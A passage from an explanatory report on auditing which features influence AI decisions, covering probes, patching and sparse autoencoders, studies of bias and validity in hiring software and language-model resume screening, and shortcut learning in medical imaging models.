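On a set of negated statements, the OLMo 2 base model had a $d'$ of 0.34 and the fine-tuned version had 3.09. Copying the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at layer 12 of 32, only for the words of the statement, raised the base model's $d'$ to 2.59, which is 82% of the improvement ($2.25/2.75$). In OLMo 2, fine-tuning had therefore changed the encoding of the statement as well, which the probes couldn't show because they were already perfect. In Apertus, the same patch never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, while copying the states after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10.

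For authorship, patching gave clearer evidence that the difference was in the readout. Halfway through Apertus's layers, copying the fine-tuned model's states for the text into the base model left the base model's $d'$ at 0.43. Copying the base model's states for the question after the text into the fine-tuned model raised the fine-tuned model's $d'$ from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's level.

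Patched models can behave unlike either original. When Laubrock joined the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus to the last 24 of the base model, the combination had a $d'$ of −0.50, worse than both. A patch with no effect can also be misleading, because lower layers may already have passed the relevant information to later positions in the prompt. In Apertus, copying the text's states had an effect in the lower layers, so an auditor should test many layers before concluding that a state doesn't matter.

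### Sparse autoencoders

Someone who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to break internal states down into recognizable concepts without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, $d_k$, and approximates each state by adding up a few of them:

$$h \approx c + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and most of the strengths $a_k$ are zero for any one state. If one entry seems to represent bookshelves, the auditor can set its strength to zero and measure the change in score.

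The sum only approximates the state, so replacing the state with it can change the score even before the auditor switches anything off. Subtracting just $a_k d_k$ from the original state avoids this. Several entries may each represent part of a concept, so switching off one could understate the concept's influence. An entry that responds to bookshelves might also respond to other furniture, and switching it off would then overstate the influence of bookshelves.

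Karvonen and Marks tried using sparse autoencoders to predict which models would become biased. Some models showed little bias with simple prompts but more with realistic ones. The researchers estimated how much each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary affected the yes-or-no decision, without switching the entries off one by one. Models with more entries related to race or gender among the most influential tended to show more bias later. If this held up, sparse autoencoders could help predict bias that a simple test of a model's outputs had missed.

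However, the evidence is weak. Karvonen and Marks had few models and many ways to analyze them, so they warn that the pattern could have come from selecting favorable results. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent. The edit that did reduce bias used averages of labeled examples and needed no autoencoder.

Laubrock cites more encouraging research that uses a related kind of dictionary to compare a base model with its post-trained version. It suggests that many of the differences occur between the user's text and the answer. Laubrock also found the changes after the text, from the middle of the network onward, using patching rather than a dictionary. This agreement supports using sparse dictionaries to find places worth testing, but it doesn't show that they can measure how much a résumé phrase affects a hiring decision.

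### What internal access adds

A counterfactual test can show whether a bookshelf changes a score, and it doesn't require a probe or an artificial internal state. Even Karvonen and Marks, who had full access to four of their models, used pairs of résumés to measure the bias and to check that their edit had reduced it.

Internal access is more useful for finding out why a model gives a valid feature too little weight. If a probe can't find the feature in any layer, the model may need better inputs or more extensive training. If the feature is there but the answer doesn't use it, a small amount of training may be enough, as it was for OLMo 2 on news texts. A probe trained on real outcomes can also serve as a predictive reference, because it shows how well a simple rule could have predicted those outcomes from the information the model had encoded. Internal access also helps with features that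 are hard to edit without changing anything else in the input. An auditor can change the name on a résumé, but can't easily change only the signs of race in an X-ray. Erasing race from the internal states avoids the need for a new image, although it may also remove medical information correlated with race.

Most of these methods require the model's weights or the ability to alter its states while it runs. Karvonen and Marks found similar biases in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they tested their internal edit only on open models. An outside auditor of a commercial hiring product could usually only change the inputs unless the vendor provided access.

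## What has been found in hiring?

Researchers have often measured which features influence hiring software, but they have seldom compared its scores with how people later performed at work. HireVue, a US company whose software records and scores video interviews, has given figures for the validity of facial expressions and other nonverbal data, but these figures don't show how much those data influenced the software's scores.

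In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about how HireVue assessed interviews. HireVue denied breaking the law, but in 2020 it announced that its algorithms no longer used applicants' facial expressions. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), an article in Fortune, reports that the company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The chief executive said such a small gain wasn't worth the concern about bias.

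These percentages don't show how much a smile or a frown changed anyone's score. A well-fitted model gives such a weak feature little weight, but a badly fitted one may not. As with error attributions, a feature's contribution to accuracy can be close to zero either because the model nearly ignores the feature or because it gives the feature about twice the best weight. The percentages also depend on what outcome HireVue's models predicted, and Kahn doesn't specify it. If they predicted supervisors' ratings, and supervisors reward the same expressions that interviewers like, even 4% could overstate the connection between expressions and performance.

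### Personality scores that change with the file

Outsiders can measure influence in a commercial product if they can buy access to it. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues spent about $3,000 on memberships of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimate personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they submitted several versions of real job seekers' materials and calculated how closely the job seekers' rankings agreed between versions. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.90 for every trait, a textbook minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

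| Change | Product | Correlations, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text instead of PDF | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Word file instead of PDF | Humantic AI | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of a résumé that doesn't mention LinkedIn | Humantic AI | −0.31 to 0.30 |
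| Same résumé, 31 days later | Humantic AI | 0.96 to 1.00 |

Changing the file format is the clearest of these tests, because saving the same résumé as a PDF can't change the applicant's personality. Crystal nevertheless gave two people a steadiness score of about 30 from plain text and about 60 from a PDF, while two others scored about half as high from the PDF as from plain text. Its steadiness scores fell into clusters, with nobody between 40 and 50, so a small difference in how the software read a file may have moved people from one cluster to another.

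The LinkedIn results are harder to interpret. When Humantic AI found a LinkedIn address in a résumé, it appeared to use information from the profile, so adding the address also changed the content it scored. The two versions were scored about four months apart, though a delay of one month made little difference. People may also describe themselves differently on LinkedIn than in a résumé, but both vendors treat the two sources as interchangeable. If both scores measured the same trait with independent errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.23 would mean the trait explained only about 23% of the variance in each.

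Rhea and colleagues also found that Humantic AI's results could depend on earlier submissions. Once the software had linked an email address to a LinkedIn profile, the researchers could change the profile's personality score by submitting a résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". An auditor who submits several versions of one person's résumé to such a product may therefore also be measuring the effect of earlier versions.

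Crystal gave the same résumé the same scores a month later, so repeating identical inputs would not have exposed its problem. Even the stable scores may not predict job performance, because the audit had no data on it.

### Résumés with a known ranking

Researchers who lack performance data can write pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met each job's required qualifications exactly. It made better candidates by adding one to three of the job's preferred qualifications, and worse ones by removing one to three required qualifications. It also made equal pairs by rewording a résumé and giving the two copies different signals of race and gender.

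Nine off-the-shelf models then compared the candidates and could decline to choose. *Criterion validity* is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chose the better candidate. *Discriminant validity* is the share of equal pairs in which it declined. The table shows six of the models. The criterion validity figures come from résumés written by Claude, and the discriminant validity figures come from software engineering jobs.

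| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% |

Scores on equal and unequal pairs need to be read together, because a program that always declined to choose would score 100% on equal pairs and 0% on unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this pattern on the hardest pairs. In 94% of its errors on unequal pairs, it declined to choose, whereas Llama 3.1 8B chose the worse candidate in 65% of its errors on such pairs. An employer could send the larger model's undecided cases to a person, but would not know which of the smaller model's choices to check.

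Rewording the prompt can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. When the researchers rephrased it by hand, Gemma declined to choose between equal candidates 89% of the time, up from 37%, but it chose the better candidate in only 69% of unequal pairs, down from 96%. It chose less often without becoming better at telling candidates apart. Most models changed much less.

When a model prefers one of two equally qualified candidates, something other than qualifications decided the choice. It could be a demographic signal, the order of the résumés or chance, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Some models justified such choices by citing better formatting, even though the formatting was similar. When awards or memberships signaled race and gender, models wrongly preferred White men to an equal candidate 14% of the time, compared with 22% to 25% for White women, Black men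 and Black women. When only names signaled race and gender, the rates for all four groups were between 10% and 12%. The larger gap with awards and memberships may partly reflect how the models interpreted the awards themselves.

These figures probably overstate the models' performance somewhat, since criterion validity fell by an average of 9 points when the researchers used résumés adapted from real ones on Reddit. On the other hand, all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer and larger ones generally did better. The models were also scored against the employer's list of qualifications rather than job performance. If a preferred qualification doesn't help anyone do the job, a model that ignores it is marked wrong, even though ignoring it wouldn't make the model worse at predicting who will work well.

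### Order, names and pronouns

When candidates are listed in random order in a prompt, their position has no predictive validity, so any influence it has on the decision is excess. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 off-the-shelf models. Each model received a job description and two invented CVs from the same profession, one with a male name and one with a female name, and had to pick the more qualified candidate. Each pair of CVs was shown twice, with the names swapped the second time, for a total of 30,690 valid decisions across 70 professions.

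| Property of the candidate | Chosen | Lead over the other candidate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 63.5% | 27.0 |
| Female name | 56.9% | 13.8 |
| Female name and a stated gender | 58.9% | 17.8 |
| Pronouns after the name | 53.0% | 6.0 |
| Labeled "Candidate A" instead of "Candidate B" | 52.3% | 4.6 |

A model would produce the 27-point lead for the first candidate if it chose by position in 27% of comparisons and by the CVs in the rest. Of the 22 models, 21 favored the first candidate and one favored the second. An employer can remove the average advantage by running each comparison in both orders and treat pairs where the answer changes as ties.

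The effect of names is less clear because, as Heckman and Siegelman argued, groups of real applicants may differ in qualities that their CVs don't state. The effect also depended on the format, as the same models showed almost no preference when they rated CVs one at a time. Women's ratings were only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model's difference was statistically significant. A very small preference can decide a forced choice between two nearly equal candidates, so Rozado's design may exaggerate how often names would matter in an ordinary applicant pool, where qualifications vary more. His design is closer to a choice among finalists. An auditor should use the same format as the employer.

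Studies that scored candidates individually have also found modest or negligible average effects of names. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, on applications for teaching jobs in Texas. The models generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the Asian, Black and Hispanic versions moderately higher than the White ones. GPT-3.5 gave similar results when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the school district with a predominantly White one in West Virginia.

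They warn against generalizing, because other studies have found disparities in the opposite direction. Context can also make a large difference, as the realistic company details did in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

### The weights on qualifications

A model can give the wrong weight to qualifications, which account for most of a screening score, as well as to names and order. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the weights that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to the attributes of invented software developers on a freelance marketplace. Scores ranged from 3 to 9, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The table shows the largest score change produced by each departure from a strong reference profile, as reported in an earlier version of the study.

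| Departure from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Skills far from those requested | −0.69 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.50 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female name | +0.002 |
| Arabic name | +0.001 |

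The penalty for too little experience was the largest, yet Sackett and colleagues estimated the average correlation between years of experience and job performance at only 0.07. This suggests that experience may have had too much influence, but doesn't establish it, because an average over many jobs may not apply to a freelancer with one year of experience on a project that asks for five.

The model was also prompted for the probability that the client would hire the freelancer, not for how well the freelancer would do the work. Clients may avoid people without a reputation, so a penalty of 1.19 points could be about right for predicting hiring but too large for predicting performance. An auditor has to choose which outcome to measure against before calling any weight excessive.

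The penalty for charging less than the client offered raises the same problem. Gemini's explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience, even though each profile already stated the freelancer's experience. Among real freelancers, a low rate might still be related to aspects of quality that the profile omits. The marketplace could check this against clients' ratings of finished projects, but those ratings exist only for freelancers clients hired.

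Although names had near-zero effects on average, Gemini weighed other attributes slightly differently depending on the name. A lack of experience lowered scores by 0.07 points less for men with Arabic names than for men with European names, while a lack of reputation lowered them by 0.07 points more. Both differences are tiny compared with the main penalties. Demographic attributes mattered more when the researchers had Gemini rank candidates side by side, much as in Rozado's comparisons.

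### Human recruiters

*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025) compares the choices of 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador with those of teams of 277 agents built on GPT-4o-mini. Each recruiter filled ten vacancies, choosing for each between two invented applicants with roughly matched qualifications. The two applicants could also differ in gender, sexual orientation or whether they came from Venezuela. The agents chose from the same set of vacancies and applicants.

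The researchers built a benchmark of the typical AI choice for each pair, then scored every recruiter on how readily they agreed with it. The average AI agent with only basic instructions scored 1.77 standard deviations above the average human, while agents that chose by coin toss scored 0.30 below it. A mixture of 89% coin-tossers and 11% basic AI agents most closely matched the distribution of human scores.

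This doesn't show that the recruiters chose at random, because a recruiter with consistent preferences unrelated to the AI's would also agree with the benchmark about half the time. Some recruiters may also have read only part of each file. The gap fell only to 1.53 when the AI agents were told to imitate particular recruiters, but it fell to 0.80 when they were also limited to the screens those recruiters had opened.

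Abril and colleagues suggest that random choice is a fair standard when two candidates are equivalent. By that standard, the AI agents' consistency means that some feature influenced their choices when it shouldn't have. But the pairs were only roughly matched, and some differed by several months of experience, so the AI agents may have responded to small real differences. Random choice would also lead to worse hires in an ordinary applicant pool, where candidates differ more. The experiment has no performance data to show whether the people or the AI agents chose better workers.

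### The missing link to job performance

Rozado, Hoffmann and colleagues, and Abril and colleagues all tested language models on invented candidates, who have no later careers to compare with the models' decisions. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications but did not assess how well the ratings reflected the applicants' quality. Vendors are better placed to collect evidence of validity, but *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* cites an investigation that found that only one of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments had published validation studies.

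A direct study would need an employer to score all applicants, hide the scores from the people who hire and later rate them, and hire some applicants with low scores. Without low-scoring hires, the study would face the problem of selective labels, because job performance is observed only for people who are hired. Supervisors who knew the scores might also repeat them in their ratings.

The study would also need many hires. An employer would need about 190 people with both scores and outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.10. Measuring the incremental validity of a single phrase or credential could take far more, so most employers would have to pool data with others or rely on a vendor that serves many employers.

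### What US rules require

Under US rules, employers need evidence of validity mainly when a hiring procedure has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign. The guidelines as adopted allow an employer to defend a procedure that has an adverse impact with a study that correlates scores with job performance, or with evidence that a test samples the work itself.

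This approach can miss excess influence. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally skilled and equally likely to have bookshelves. The score $x + z$ then selects both groups at the same rate, as a lottery would, so it has no adverse impact even though half of its variance comes from a useless feature.

Excess influence can also cause an adverse impact that an overall validity study appears to justify. Suppose two groups are equally skilled, but one averages half a standard deviation lower on the bookshelf feature. A cutoff that accepts 50% of the other group accepts only 36% of this one, a ratio of 0.72. Within each group, the score still correlates 0.50 with performance, which would look like good evidence of validity. But the bookshelf feature causes all of the disparity, and dropping it would also raise the correlation to 0.71. Federal law lets applicants challenge a valid procedure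 by pointing to an equally useful alternative with less impact, and a feature-by-feature audit could identify one.

The ratio also depends on the cutoff. If the employer in this example accepted only the top 16% of the first group, it would accept about 9% of the second, and the ratio would fall to 0.55. In Gaebler and colleagues' original applications, GPT-3.5 gave its highest rating to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White applicants. With a slightly lower cutoff, White applicants passed more often, and with a still lower one, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, but they show how an employer could get different ratios from the same scores.

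New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, deals only with impact. According to Gaebler and colleagues (2024), an employer that uses an automated tool to classify or recommend candidates must have an independent auditor calculate each race and gender group's selection rate relative to that of the most selected group, and must publish the results. The audit doesn't have to examine validity or the influence of particular features, and the law doesn't require the employer to act on a disparity. Employers decide whether the law covers them, and only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

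### The case against Workday

Thousands of employers use the software at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The suit also includes claims under California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026).

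More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

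The November filings are about whether applicants may sue together, not whether the software discriminated. The court has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027. Workday also argues that the three disputed tools, which match résumés to jobs or find past applicants, came from two developers who trained them on different data. It says each customer chooses whether to turn the tools on and how to configure them. If so, the same feature could have a large influence at one employer and none at another, and an auditor would have to test each configuration separately.

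## What has been found in medical imaging?

Medical imaging researchers usually have a diagnosis for every patient, so they can check a model's answers against it, which isn't possible in studies of invented job applicants. But they have less control over the features than an employer who decides what an application form asks, because an X-ray records whatever was in front of the scanner. Besides the lungs, a chest X-ray may show the patient's position, tubes on the chest and the metal marker a technician placed in the corner. The scanner's make and settings also affect the image.

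Hospital routines can leave traces in medical images that correlate with disease. Staff take portable scanners to patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, and surgeons draw on the skin around moles they plan to remove. At a hospital with these routines, the type of scanner or the presence of ink helps to predict the diagnosis, and a network can learn to use it as a shortcut. At a hospital with different routines, the same trace may predict nothing, but the network will still respond to it.

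### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

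Much of the higher figure came from telling the hospitals apart. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient therefore had an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify either hospital from an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia network could have used the same information.

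Knowing the hospital doesn't help compare two patients at the same hospital. On such comparisons, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, neither better than its AUC in Indiana. The AUC of 0.931 was therefore misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data, since a doctor at Mount Sinai only needs to compare Mount Sinai patients.

Zech and colleagues then drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The table gives the AUC of a network trained on each set, next to the AUC of predicting from the hospital alone, calculated from the hospitals' pneumonia rates.

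| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the networks did better on images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. It's weaker evidence that doing so made them worse in Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 patients with pneumonia and the intervals around its figures overlap.

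Training and using a model in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken in inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

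### Ink and scale bars beside moles

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

| Photographs | Benign moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | Melanomas found, of 23 | AUC |
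|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

This is a counterfactual test on real skin, so it avoids the side effects of computer-edited images. Every mole appeared with and without ink, so ink had no predictive validity in the test and all of its influence was excess. The cropped photographs are less useful for measuring that influence. They produced fewer false alarms than the photographs that never had ink, so cropping must have changed something else that affected the model's decisions.

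The AUC fell much less than the number of false alarms rose, probably because ink raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas together. That would push many benign moles over the cutoff but change the ranking less. Raising the cutoff would help if every mole had ink, but in a clinic where only some do, an inked benign mole could still score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

The researchers suspect that ink was more common on melanomas in the network's training images. In a later study, Winkler, Sies, Fink and their coauthors added scale bars to photographs of skin lesions. Four of the bars reduced the share of benign lesions the network classified correctly to between 0% and 43.9%.

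### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to see what the networks had learned. Their training data included 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH.

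The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks lost as much, so network size did not explain it. The Spanish data also included patients who had tested positive but whose X-rays might look normal. The loss remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

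One study looked for shortcuts by training a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The model changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease being diagnosed, but it often changed the image's corner markers and edges too. A generative model doesn't separate medically relevant changes from irrelevant ones, so someone who knows what radiologists look for has to judge them.

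DeGrave and colleagues then edited images, swapping the corner markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These are single examples, but the comparison with 1,000 random patches makes it unlikely that an arbitrary edit would have had the same effect. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models to allow for chance differences in training.

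An auditor can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each built to detect only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the property predicts the label in that dataset. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A dataset may still contain shortcuts that no detector was built to find.

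### Knees and diet

A team at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, chose outcomes that a knee X-ray shouldn't reveal and trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). The networks achieved AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Health Imaging, *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*).

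Geography could explain some of this. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, a separate study of the same collection of X-rays, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinic an image came from with over 95% accuracy and found that patients differed considerably between clinics. If people near one clinic eat more beans, recognizing the clinic helps predict who eats them. A knee X-ray may also give clues to a patient's sex or weight, which could be related to beer drinking, so some of the predictive accuracy might hold at other clinics.

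Adjusting for differences between clinics or scanner manufacturers didn't solve the problem, because the networks found other patterns. The study is a warning against treating accurate prediction as a medical discovery. The researchers acknowledge it doesn't show that networks trained to diagnose arthritis use the clinic or the scanner.

### What a test at another hospital can miss

Testing at an outside hospital is the simplest audit in this field, because it needs no list of suspected shortcuts. If a model depends on a feature that is predictive only at the hospital that supplied its training data, its accuracy should fall elsewhere. But accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as differences in labeling. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used.

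A model can also pass a test on outside data while using a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both new and original hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both sets of data, a network can use it without losing accuracy. Shortcuts may therefore also account for some of the half that their models retained.

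Editing or masking part of the image tests a suspected feature more directly. *RoentMod* describes a generative tool that adds a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. Adding one disease also raised existing models' predictions for others. The models may have learned a shortcut, predicting diseases together because they tend to occur together. The diseases may also look alike, or the tool may have added signs of more than one. To tell these explanations apart, radiologists could read the edited images without knowing which disease the tool was meant to add. If they see only that disease and the model predicts two, the problem is more likely to be in the model than in the image.

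### Race and the shortcut test

Some possible shortcuts are invisible to doctors. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On data from other hospitals, the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers could not find what in the images revealed a patient's race. Predicting race from age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUC of only about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 in one collection. A ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole, so masking one region would not remove the information.

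The result may not apply to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and didn't generalize well to another institution. Its experiments suggest the networks inferred race from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

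As Glocker and colleagues argued about probes, being able to predict race doesn't show that a disease model uses it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, by Brown and colleagues, goes further by deliberately changing how much a model encodes. For age, the test works as follows:

1. Train a network to detect a disease, and add a second output that predicts age from the same internal state.
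2. During training, push the shared layers to make age either easier or harder to predict. Repeat this at 25 strengths, with five networks for each.
3. For each of the 125 networks, measure how accurately a simple predictor can read age from the internal state, and how much the disease error rates vary with age.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two.

The test flags a shortcut when networks that encode age more strongly also have more unequal error rates. A positive correlation in the table means that stronger encoding went with more unequal error rates.

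| Finding and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Same, in data where patients with fluid were 11 years older on average | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Same, in data with ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

For fluid around the lungs, Brown and colleagues also compared networks from which age could be predicted equally well, to within about nine years. Error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the data with the 11-year gap.

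The acne model was much worse at recognizing acne in older patients, but the test did not detect a shortcut. The cause could be something else, such as too few examples of acne in older people. However, the correlation of 0.18 for acne isn't much smaller than the 0.22 that was taken as evidence of a shortcut for fluid around the lungs. The two results fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold, but that is weak evidence that the models work differently.

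The test also measures more than excess influence. If a disease is more common in older people, a model that gives age exactly the right weight will tend to give them higher scores, so it will detect a larger share of their cases and raise more false alarms. Its error rates will differ by age even though age has no excess influence. Brown and colleagues partly allow for this by calling an effect a shortcut only when using the attribute doesn't considerably improve performance, but they leave the user to decide how much improvement is considerable.

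### Whether a fix survives a change of hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yang and colleagues, tested whether methods for removing demographic shortcuts still work at other hospitals. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods. One penalizes the network for encoding a patient's demographic group, and another concentrates training on the group with the worst results.

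On new images from Boston, models with ordinary training missed cases of enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. The best fixes nearly closed this gap with little loss of accuracy. In some cases, though, they worsened other measures, such as how well the predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease in each group.

The improvement often didn't carry over to images from other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. Accuracy carried over much more reliably, so a hospital that checked only accuracy might not notice the change in fairness.

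A network trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate there. When the same network was used in Boston without any changes, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers with data from only one hospital choose the network that encodes the least demographic information, among those that are accurate enough. Across 42 comparisons, this led to smaller gaps at outside hospitals, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. They also recommend monitoring models after hospitals start using them. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation and relied on the developer's own assessment.

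### Withholding the image

Newer models accept a written question along with an image, so another possible shortcut is guessing the answer from the question's wording. Auditors test for this by removing the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on general-purpose models, using multiple-choice questions from the medical journals New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA.

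| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

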